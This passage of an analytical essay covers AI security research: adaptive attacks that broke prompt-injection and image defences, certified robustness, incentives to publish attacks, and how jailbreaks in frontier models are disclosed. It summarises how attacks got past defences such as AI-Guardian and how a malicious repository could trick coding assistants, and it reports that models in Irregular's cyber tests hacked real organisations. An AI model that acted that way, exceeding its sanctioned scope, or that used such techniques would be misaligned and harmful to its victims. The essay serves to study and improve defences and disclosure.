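Some researchers whose defences were broken have since adopted the stricter tests. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner worked on both StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, and Wagner also co-wrote the ICLR study. In *SecOPD*, which Chen and Wagner supervised, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) accept that Meta-SecAlign fails against strong attacks. They applied the defence to a recent open-weight model and measured how often three kinds of attack succeeded. A set of fixed attacks worked 28.9% of the time and a basic adaptive attack 5.5%. PISmith, which trains a separate language model to attack each defended model, succeeded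 on 94.0% of the examples within ten attempts, compared with 97.9% when the model had no defence.

In this case the basic "adaptive" attack was weaker than the fixed ones, so readers can't tell from the word "adaptive" alone how demanding a test was.

The new defence, SecOPD, tries to correct a problem with earlier training methods, which judged a whole response at once. A model may answer the user's question and then also obey the hidden instruction, so part of its response is good. SecOPD instead judges each word or part of a word by how likely the original model would have been to write it if the hidden instruction had not been there. PISmith succeeded against SecOPD on only 9.0% of the examples.

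That is a large improvement against one of the strongest automated attacks. There is weaker evidence that SecOPD also protects assistants that take actions. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for such assistants, Peng and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time against SecOPD and 5.5% against Meta-SecAlign, but they used one of the benchmark's fixed attacks. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks had succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign before Nasr's team raised the rate to 96%.

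Meta-SecAlign looks much safer in another recent paper. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against it only 12.5% of the time with one small model and 5.0% with another. The paper's own defence lowered those rates to 2.92% and 3.75%. But the same attacks succeeded only about 32% and 14% of the time against the undefended models, and attacks that usually fail without a defence are a weak test of one.

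*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tests JBShield, a jailbreak defence whose authors had reported attack success of 0% in some settings. Derya and Sunar designed an attack around the way JBShield detects jailbreaks, and it got past the detector up to 53.4% of the time and past the full defence up to 30.7%. They then proposed their own detector and designed an attack on it, assuming an attacker who knew everything about it. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing. Outsiders will probably find attacks that succeed more often, because few researchers try as hard to break their own work as a rival would.

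### Does security review catch weak defences?

All the broken image defences described so far came from ML venues. Two papers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy suggest that security reviewers, even though they insist on a threat model, don't always notice when a defence hasn't been tested against the attacker it describes.

In 2023, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published AI-Guardian, a defence for image classifiers that applied a secret change to each picture before the model classified it. Its designers claimed 98% robustness. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, reduced this to 8%. He showed that an attacker could work out the secret change by sending pictures to the system and studying the answers, which the designers had not tested for. GPT-4 wrote all of the attack code from Carlini's descriptions.

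A reviewer could have seen warning signs in the AI-Guardian paper without running any code. The paper reported that attackers succeeded less than 15% of the time even when they could replace the central 90% of an image. It also reported a success rate under 30% when attackers could change every pixel by twice its full range, which is enough to turn any picture into any other. AI-Guardian's authors shared their code, discussed the attack with Carlini and acknowledged that it worked.

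A year later the symposium accepted a paper on SABRE, a defence that cleans up an image before classifying it. The paper reported that SABRE cut the success rate of the best attacks on small colour pictures from 29% to 11%. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found a mistake in the testing code that replaced a useful gradient with a much worse one. After he corrected one line, SABRE classified none of the altered pictures correctly.

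The SABRE team then released three revised versions, and Carlini broke each of them on the colour pictures by changing one line of code or one setting. By his account, the team first told him that a rounding step was essential to the defence and that they had left it out of the code by accident. They later removed the step and said that this version matched the original experiments.

The SABRE paper had warning signs too. In a test on speech recordings, SABRE was more accurate under one of the attacks (95.68%) than with no attack (83.57%). The paper also compared SABRE with ME-Net, one of the 13 defences that Tramèr's team had broken, without mentioning that it had been broken. Carlini gave GPT-4 an image from the paper and a checklist from the 2019 evaluation guidelines that he and his colleagues had written, and asked what looked suspicious. GPT-4 correctly identified two impossible results.

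These two cases show that requiring a threat model isn't enough. Checking SABRE's code wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because an evaluator who ran its faulty test would probably have reproduced the faulty result. Carlini chose AI-Guardian partly because it was obviously insecure, so the cases can't show that security venues accept more weak defences than ML venues do.

A conference could ask one reviewer of each defence paper to go through the checklist, and another to spend a day trying to break the defence. Carlini says breaking a published defence against adversarial examples typically takes an expert a few hours, and language models have since become much better at writing code. Defences for language models would take longer to break, because the best attacks on them often depend on human ingenuity.

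### Defences with a proof

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a particular input, no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. Researchers therefore don't have to guess which attacks to try.

One common method is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original picture can't alter the result. The size of the change it can withstand is:

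r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the amount of noise, p₁ is a cautiously low estimate of the winning answer's share of the vote, and p₂ is a cautiously high estimate of the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on the normal distribution, or bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the estimates are 90% and 10%, r is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

The winning answer would stay the same whether the attacker changed a single pixel by 0.64 or 10,000 pixels by 0.0064 each. The estimates come from a random sample, so there is a small, known chance that the guarantee is wrong.

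*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* argues that this research is worthwhile because a proof ends the cycle in which new attacks follow each new defence. The guarantee will still hold when somebody invents a better attack, unlike an untested claim of 98% robustness. The 2023 paper also calls resistance to small changes a minimal requirement for models in security-critical applications.

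A certificate holds only for the kind of change it covers, which usually excludes even a slight rotation of the picture. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) also point out that a certificate doesn't mean the answer is right. A classifier that calls everything a cat would earn a certificate for every picture. An attacker may also submit an already altered picture, and the system could certify its wrong answer.

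Certificates can help attackers who are allowed to see them, because they show where not to look for a picture that will fool the model. Randomised smoothing also requires many runs of the model for each picture, and some exact methods need too much time and memory for large models. Cullen and colleagues worry that users who hear the word "guaranteed" will drop other protections.

Researchers can avoid that misunderstanding by stating the guarantee in full: "No change smaller than 0.64 by this measure will alter the answer, whether or not the answer is correct." This claim is narrower than most people want, but a cleverer attack can't refute it.

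### Why there are more attacks than defences

Because defences are so hard to establish, researchers may prefer to publish attacks. Zhang (2026) tried to measure this in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*. He collected 16 papers that systematise parts of the field, mostly from security venues and SaTML, and sorted the works they cite into attacks and defences. After removing duplicates, he counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers. Security venues published 189 of the attacks and 90 of the defences, while AI venues published 332 attacks and 297 defences.

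| Conference | Field | Attack papers for each defence paper |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |
| AAAI | General AI | 0.71 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.00 |
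| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |

Computer vision conferences are the main exception. Zhang attributes their high ratios to adversarial examples, which made attacks a standard way to test image classifiers, while it was hard for defences to gain credibility. The ratios of 10 and 17 probably also reflect very small numbers of defence papers.

These are counts of cited papers, so they don't directly measure what the conferences publish. They also depend heavily on the choice of the 16 systematisation papers. One, about attacks by people who can't see inside a model, cites 172 attacks and five defences, while another, about certified defences, cites 19 attacks and 162 defences.

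With duplicates included, the 16 papers contain 1.40 attacks for every defence. Without the paper on attacks, the ratio falls to 1.10, and without the one on certified defences, it rises to 1.92. The certified defences probably appeared mostly at ML venues, so that one paper may explain much of those venues' apparent preference for defence. The difference between the two fields could be real, but a count of everything each conference published would be much better evidence.

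Zhang also checked 21 other surveys. In the 15 for which he could calculate a ratio, the average was 2.15 attacks for each defence.

He attributes this to researchers getting more credit for attacks. An author can publish an attack that works on one version of one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work on many models, withstand attackers who adapt to it, and leave the model fast and useful. A defence paper also loses much of its value once somebody breaks the defence, whereas an attack remains a discovery even after somebody fixes the vulnerability. University researchers can demonstrate an attack more easily than they can build protection into a commercial product, and companies often keep their defences private.

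Zhang considers whether a surplus of attacks is healthy, since researchers may need to understand threats before they can defend against them. He accepts this for newer subjects, but notes that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, when researchers already understood several kinds of attack well. The gap narrows after 2022, but he thinks this is mainly because systematisation papers take time to cite recent work.

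The other reply is that enough defences already exist and the difficulty is getting companies to use them. A defence may slow a product down or require new hardware. Zhang partly agrees, and concludes that the field should reward engineering and deployment as well as new defences. He doesn't say how conferences should do this.

Publishing more defences won't necessarily make anyone safer. In Zhang's sample, the ML venues accept relatively more of them, and they also accepted the defences that Athalye's and Tramèr's teams broke. Reviewers could do more good by rewarding honest tests, even when the results are modest. Reporting that a defence stops 60% of strong adaptive attacks is more informative than reporting that it stops 99% of an old list of attacks.

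### Why language model defences are harder to test

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, think defences are harder to test honestly on language models than on image classifiers. With an image classifier, researchers can limit how much the attacker may change and use gradients to find an attack close to the worst case. With a chatbot, an attacker can type anything, and researchers also have to agree on which answers are harmful. Text can't be adjusted in tiny steps as pixels can, so automated searches are inefficient and people often find better attacks. A failed automated attack is therefore much weaker evidence that a defence works than it would be for images.

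If a defence filters answers with a language model similar to the one that judges them, both models may miss the same harmful answers, giving the defence a nearly perfect score. A model could also pass by refusing every request, so researchers have to check that it remains useful for an open-ended range of tasks.

Newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average but argue that the worst case has barely improved, since most models still give harmful answers under a determined attack. How much this matters depends on the harm a successful attack could do. A shop may accept that its assistant occasionally gives away a discount, but even one answer that helps somebody make a weapon could be too many.

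They recommend that researchers say whether their work addresses a real security problem or aims to advance the science. For scientific work, they prefer narrow problems with precise rules, such as small changes to images.

### Can a partial defence be claimed honestly?

Companies increasingly combine several imperfect defences. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss just 1% only if their errors are unrelated. If both miss the same kind of message, an attacker who knows this can get through both every time. Nasr's team found that its attacks still worked against several filters combined, though it considered filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

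Another kind of layer limits what the model can do instead of trying to recognise bad text. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine sets of defences with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. Programs can detect a known secret far more reliably than a harmful idea, and this check let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

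Other systems check each of an assistant's proposed actions against fixed rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) warns that most of the evidence for these systems still comes from static tests. The researchers tried an adaptive attack on one such system, Progent. Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers describe this as a single small test, with a weak model and one handwritten type of attack.

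Rules about actions also have limits that better testing won't remove. They don't stop a chatbot from saying something harmful, and they can fail if a user pastes an attacker's text into a request that the system treats as trusted. They may also make the assistant less useful. Narisetty and colleagues report that an assistant using one such system, CaMeL, completed 77% of benchmark tasks under attack, compared with 84% without it.

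*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) proves that untrusted text can't authorise an action. It treats how well the model ignores misleading instructions as a separate question, which it only measures. In a small test of 30 scenarios, adaptive attackers sometimes got the model to do a different task, such as writing a haiku, but never got an action authorised.

The travel agency's supplier could make its claims in the same way. It could promise that no email will make the assistant send out the customer list without an employee's approval, because ordinary code enforces that rule. It could separately report that its filter stopped, say, 17 of 20 hired attackers who knew the filter's design and had two weeks to practise. The promise would still depend on correct code and an attentive employee, but a customer could see what the approval rule and the filter each contribute.

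Such a claim should also state how many attempts the attacker had. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, on prompt injection in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed about 99% of the time, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. A company that published only the 4.7% figure would mislead customers about how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

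Layered systems are harder for outsiders to check, especially if the company keeps the details secret. Rando's team accepts that such systems have protected users, but worries that secrecy will prevent researchers from finding serious faults before attackers do. To avoid this without publishing every detail, a company can hire human attackers and tell them about every defence in the system, as Nasr and his colleagues recommend.

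## Reporting flaws in frontier models

Hired attackers won't find every gap in a company's defences, so outsiders need somewhere to report the gaps they find. This matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers run many of these on their own servers (hosted models) and release others as open-weight models that anyone can download.

Security researchers tell the developer first because they assume that one party can fix the flaw, that the fix will end the exposure, and that nobody will sue or ban them for reporting it. Machine learning researchers who publish at once assume that openness gets flaws repaired sooner and that published attacks do little harm. How well these assumptions hold depends partly on who controls the model:

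| Assumption | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One party can fix the flaw | Usually, unless other companies share it | No, the developer can only improve the next version |
| A fix ends the exposure | Often for the reported technique, rarely for variations | Not for copies already downloaded |
| The reporter is legally safe | Seldom certain | More often, since researchers test their own copy |
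| Openness speeds repair | Mainly when the developer ignores private reports | Yes, because many people can build protections |
| Published attacks do little harm | Less true as models gain dangerous skills | Often, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals |

### Who can fix it?

A company can repair a jailbreak for everybody if it works only on that company's chatbot, but people often reach the same model by several routes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which people use on a website, through a programming interface, and inside other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that, to repair a flaw, they need to know the model's version and the route used to reach it, but most reporting forms have no specific question about either.

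The same flaw can also affect several companies' products. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, describes one that the security company Wiz found in six AI coding assistants. A malicious code repository could make an assistant show its user a misleading approval request. If the user approved it, the assistant might change files outside the project or run the attacker's code.

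Amazon and Cursor fixed the flaw and issued CVE identifiers. Google also fixed it, but its identifier was still pending. Anthropic disputed that the flaw was a vulnerability, although it had added warnings to its assistant nine days before receiving Wiz's report. The makers of the other two assistants were still working on the flaw in July 2026. Each company could protect only its own customers, so Wiz had to choose a publication date for all six.

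### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

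The US government learned of the finding and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users lost access within about five hours of the government's letter. Fable became available again on 1 July.

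Accounts of what happened before the shutdown conflict. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, 2026). Coordinated disclosure is meant to give developers a fair chance to respond before others act. If the source is right, the government acted before Anthropic had that chance, whereas Sacks's account implies that Anthropic heard about the problem first and did nothing.

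They also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the report at Anthropic's request, and said she was not being paid for it. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she called the behaviour "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence.

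Anthropic fixed the problem by training a better classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, rather than retraining Fable. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report. As the broken defences for language models showed, such a result can reveal little about how well a defence handles attacks designed to get round it.

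Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The company therefore tries to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch the people using them. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to study attacks. Developers can't monitor an open-weight model this way once people run their own copies.

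A second case makes the US government's response look inconsistent. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks, often within hours. *Policy Pulse* reports that some let the model carry out long tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The White House approved the wider release on 8 July. The government had restricted Fable because of a narrow jailbreak, so severity alone doesn't explain why it treated the two models differently.

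### Scoring a jailbreak

After the Fable dispute, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from 0 to 4. In Anthropic's published draft, assessors first ask how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools. If it adds nothing, they stop and rate it 0. Anthropic would presumably give Amazon's finding that rating.

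Otherwise, assessors also score how many kinds of task the jailbreak works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total gives a minimum rating, which assessors may raise if, for example, no fix is likely soon.

Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model to find it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score 0.

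The last question may give researchers the wrong incentive. A public technique gets the full score for being easy to obtain, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0. Anthropic plans to match its response to the severity rating, so a researcher who keeps a technique confidential could wait longer for a fix than one who publishes it. This partly makes sense because a public attack is more urgent. But assessors could also record the rating the jailbreak would have after publication, so that the developer knows how severe it will be when the embargo ends.

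### When models have dangerous skills

Many machine learning researchers formed their publishing habits when a successful attack made a classifier mislabel a panda as a gibbon. Publishing such an attack gave almost nobody a new way to hurt people. That risk is harder to rule out when the model under attack can do skilled work in hacking or biology.

Suppose publishing a jailbreak leads 10,000 more people to try it, and one of them wants to hurt others. With an older chatbot, that person might get a poor summary of an encyclopaedia article. With a model that can plan an attack and correct its user's mistakes, they might carry out one they could never have managed alone. Publication is much more dangerous in the second case, even though the number of malicious users is the same.

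In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has trained members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. They also cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Old techniques that no longer work alone may therefore still help attackers who combine them.

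More capable models have also become harder to jailbreak. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team got past the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, but needed much more effort as developers improved those safeguards. If a jailbreak takes experts weeks to find, publishing it saves attackers more work than publishing one that anybody could find in an afternoon. Better safeguards can therefore strengthen the case for keeping jailbreaks secret.

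Publishing details of a flaw adds less danger if a weaker public model can already do the task that the flaw makes possible. Researchers should therefore check what other models can do before they release more details.

Reports of flaws in open-weight models are most useful before release, when the developer can still remove dangerous training data, add protections or keep the weights private.

When private reports get no answer, going public is still a good way to speed up repair. A security researcher who got no reply to a report about a browser flaw would normally set a date and publish. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, using the address it gave for such reports. He included screenshots of extremely harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. He couldn't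 safely threaten to publish the jailbreak, because doing so could have helped people build weapons.

He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports, since a written record could later help someone prove negligence. A company could also fail to reply because its team is small or disorganised. A researcher who gets no reply can tell the public that a jailbreak exists and that the company hasn't responded, while withholding how it works. This puts some pressure on the company, though much less than publishing a working attack would, because outsiders can't check the claim.

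### Protecting the person who reports

Finding a jailbreak usually requires asking a model for material that the company's terms forbid. The company could close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. Many companies promise safe harbour to people who report ordinary security vulnerabilities, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this protection may not cover jailbreaks if the reporting policy excludes them. Piao and colleagues found that most vendor policies that mentioned jailbreaks in 2025 excluded them.

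In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). Researchers need both protections because a company can end a study by closing an account, without suing anyone.

A company's promise can't bind anyone else, however. Prosecutors could still bring charges, and the owner of another system that the researcher accessed during the test could sue. In Britain, researchers have asked for a legal defence under the Computer Misuse Act, but *Policy Pulse* reported in July 2026 that this reform had no scheduled date. The version under discussion would not cover bug bounty work or writing demonstration code.

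Researchers who download an open-weight model face less risk because they have no account to lose and don't need to access anyone else's computer. But they can still break the law through what the model produces. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children, which may be illegal even to possess or attach to a report. They found that few of the 12 reporting systems they examined gave any guidance on this, and they recommend referring people to the proper authorities instead of collecting evidence through an ordinary form.

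### Bounties for jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier round, in which the company invited researchers to find universal jailbreaks in safeguards it had not yet deployed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers must now apply to join either bounty and sign a confidentiality agreement.

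Anthropic also accepts jailbreaks for cyberattacks, under very different terms:

| | Anthropic's weapons bounty | Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Researchers it has accepted | Anyone |
| Payment | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality agreement | Required | None |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
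| Telling other affected developers | Unclear | Explicitly allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the government had restricted Fable. Another possible reason is that the details of a weapons jailbreak may stay dangerous for longer. But this would justify withholding only the prompts and answers, not the jailbreak's existence or how long the repair took.

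Outsiders know little about the results of these bounties because participants can't publish without permission. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable. Researchers may have tested it thoroughly and failed, or the most skilled may have stayed away. The public can't tell which without knowing how many people took part, how long they worked and what they found.

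Google excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty and directs users to the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found no way to explain a technique or check what happened to a report. Google says fixing problems like jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

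Mozilla's 0DIN bounty programme pays for jailbreaks in different companies' models. In *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11*, 0DIN says it tests each model against every attack that has worked before. An independent programme can find a weakness that several developers share, but it has to persuade each of them to act.

### Confidentiality agreements

A confidentiality agreement can protect the public for a while. Outside evaluators may see an unreleased model or learn how its safeguards work, and a developer would probably refuse them access if they could publish everything immediately. Keeping an unreleased model's flaws confidential also leaves no customers exposed.

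These reasons are weaker once the model is on sale and the developer has fixed the flaw. Anthropic's weapons bounty still bars participants from discussing "even resolved" jailbreaks without consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all findings and communications. Unlike a normal embargo, these restrictions can last indefinitely. If the same jailbreak works on a rival's model, a researcher may also be unsure whether they can legally warn that company.

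Confidentiality can distort the public evidence about model safety. If evaluators test ten models and developers allow them to publish only the six reassuring results, readers will think the models are safer than they are, even if every published result is accurate. An evaluator's agreement with a developer should therefore at least allow the evaluator to disclose that they did the test, what access they had, and whether the developer restricted publication.

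Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements to cover harmful answers and full prompts, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms once a flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed. They also want exceptions that let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in better terms but also knows the current ones well. He says that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own dates for fixes, and don't guarantee that they will act.

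For the longer term, the pair propose an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, tell every affected developer at once, and help the researcher publish when the embargo ended. It would also publish how long each developer took to fix flaws. But it would hold many unfixed jailbreaks, so a single break-in or dishonest employee could do more damage there than at any one company.

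### Reports about flaws of every kind

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) wanted reporting to cover biased decisions and other faults as well as attacks. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. The developer would have to write down the purpose and limits in an extended "model card", a document describing what a model is for.

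For example, the developer of a translation app might use its card to promise accurate translations of everyday text but not of poetry. A clumsy translation of a sonnet would then be a known limitation, but regularly dropping the word "not" from shop notices would be a flaw. A developer could avoid most complaints by promising very little, so Cattell and colleagues want the card to expand when many people start using a model for something its developer hadn't planned, such as reading medical leaflets.

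Cattell and colleagues also want reports to show a pattern, not just a single mistake, much like the CVE rule on imperfect detection. If the developer and the reporter disagreed, an independent panel would decide. Such a panel would have been useful in the Fable dispute, but the big developers' bounty programs have nothing like it, and Cattell and colleagues had only planned a pilot when they wrote their paper.

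*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others, names three obstacles to reporting: AI researchers have no habit of it, there are few places to send reports, and the law doesn't protect outside evaluators. Longpre's co-authors include people from both security and machine learning, such as Nicholas Carlini and Lauren McIlvenny of CERT. The paper recommends standard reports, wider reporting programmes with safe harbour, and a system for passing each report to everyone the flaw affects.

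FLARE-AI is an attempt to build a system for reporting flaws in AI models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including some who worked for the main developers. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many AI researchers didn't know about the existing channels, and those who had found a flaw in several models had to fill in a different form for each company.

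A researcher using FLARE-AI first states whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. Researchers can't report such images through the program, so it provides guidance on where to report them. For other flaws, later questions depend on earlier answers, and only six fields are required. The program then suggests developers, coordinators and public databases that may need the report. The researcher chooses which of them to send it to, or downloads it without sending it. The program doesn't store a copy by default, which avoids creating a central collection of unfixed flaws.

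Researchers would still have to choose recipients carefully, because sending an unrepaired jailbreak to a public incident database could amount to full disclosure, and every extra recipient increases the risk of a leak. FLARE-AI was still an early demonstration in 2026, although several organisations had promised to connect to it. It sends reports into CERT/CC's existing coordination process, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that its success depends on developers choosing to take part. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

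### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

An evaluator can also set its own disclosure rules, as Transluce did in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026. The policy follows AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, which requires evaluators to publish a responsible disclosure policy and follow it (requirement 5.4).

Transluce normally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days if the system is publicly available. Transluce and the developer can agree on a longer delay if the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. If the vulnerability may affect other companies' systems, Transluce may tell those companies too. Transluce counts a problem as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, is widely seen as undesirable, is likely to give malicious people real help in causing harm soon, and has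 a specific, feasible fix.

Most other problems are "behavioural flaws", such as a chatbot that flatters its users, manipulates them or handles a mental health crisis badly. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether the flaw can be fixed, whether the developer is likely to fix it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. If a chatbot encourages people to stop taking their medicine, for example, parents and doctors may need to know at once, and publishing the flaw would help attackers very little.

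This is a sensible way to combine the two communities' habits, but Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability may exclude some universal jailbreaks, which Transluce lists as vulnerabilities. Some may have no known repair and so fail the definition's last condition. Under a strict reading, the normal rule of telling the developer first wouldn't apply to some of the most dangerous findings. An exception partly addresses this by letting Transluce withhold details that would do more harm than good, especially when nobody can patch the model. It would be simpler to remove the condition about repairs from the definition and consider repairs only when deciding how long to wait.

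Transluce may also keep some attack examples private to test a developer's fix. Under a more debatable exception, it may publish without first warning the developer if the developer has repeatedly retaliated against researchers or has no reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour. This gives developers a reason to treat researchers well, and researchers shouldn't have to risk a lawsuit. But publishing this way could expose the developer's customers, who did nothing wrong. Transluce could instead warn the developer through CERT/CC, which accepts anonymous reports, and still publish after 60 days.

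Confidentiality agreements also take precedence over the policy. If Transluce has signed one in exchange for special access, it promises to follow the spirit of its policy as far as the agreement allows. The 60-day limit therefore may not cover every evaluation Transluce does. The promise would be easier to trust if Transluce published a list of the agreements that restrict disclosure, even without naming the flaws.

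### One fault, four announcements

Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can hack, showed in 2026 that an evaluator may have to report its own mistake. During tests in May, models meant to attack simulated targets had live internet access. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations using simple methods such as guessing weak passwords. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An OpenAI model attacked a website that happened to have the same name as its target.

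Irregular told the developers about the incidents in late July, and they made separate announcements. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged an incident and that Meta's became public the following week. Google didn't confirm until mid-September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems.

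Irregular described the incidents as a single issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the separate announcements made it look as if four companies had each lost control of a model, when most of the problem was one supplier's badly configured test. The configuration explains how the models reached the internet but not why they then attacked real systems, so the incidents are still evidence of how the models behave.

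On 7 August, Martin reported that Irregular had declined to say whether other clients were affected. Irregular said then that it was still investigating and had no open issues. It later said that it had already told Google by that date. If the fault was fixed by August, the remaining six weeks of silence seem to have protected no one, unless Google was still checking what had happened or contacting the companies involved.

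A single announcement date agreed by all five companies would have given the public a more accurate picture, but it might have delayed Anthropic's announcement until the slowest company was ready. It would have been better if Irregular had announced the fault and the number of affected developers as soon as it had closed the internet connection and warned the victims. Each developer could then have published the details of its own incident later.

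Neither community's disclosure rules fit this case well, because they cover flaws that researchers find in other people's systems. Even AEF-1's disclosure requirement concerns vulnerabilities that evaluators discover, not damage done during the tests. Here, as in the Linux kernel affair, the experiment itself caused the harm. Irregular responded by starting work on guidance for running such tests safely. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported in late August that developers and security firms were reconsidering how they test advanced models.

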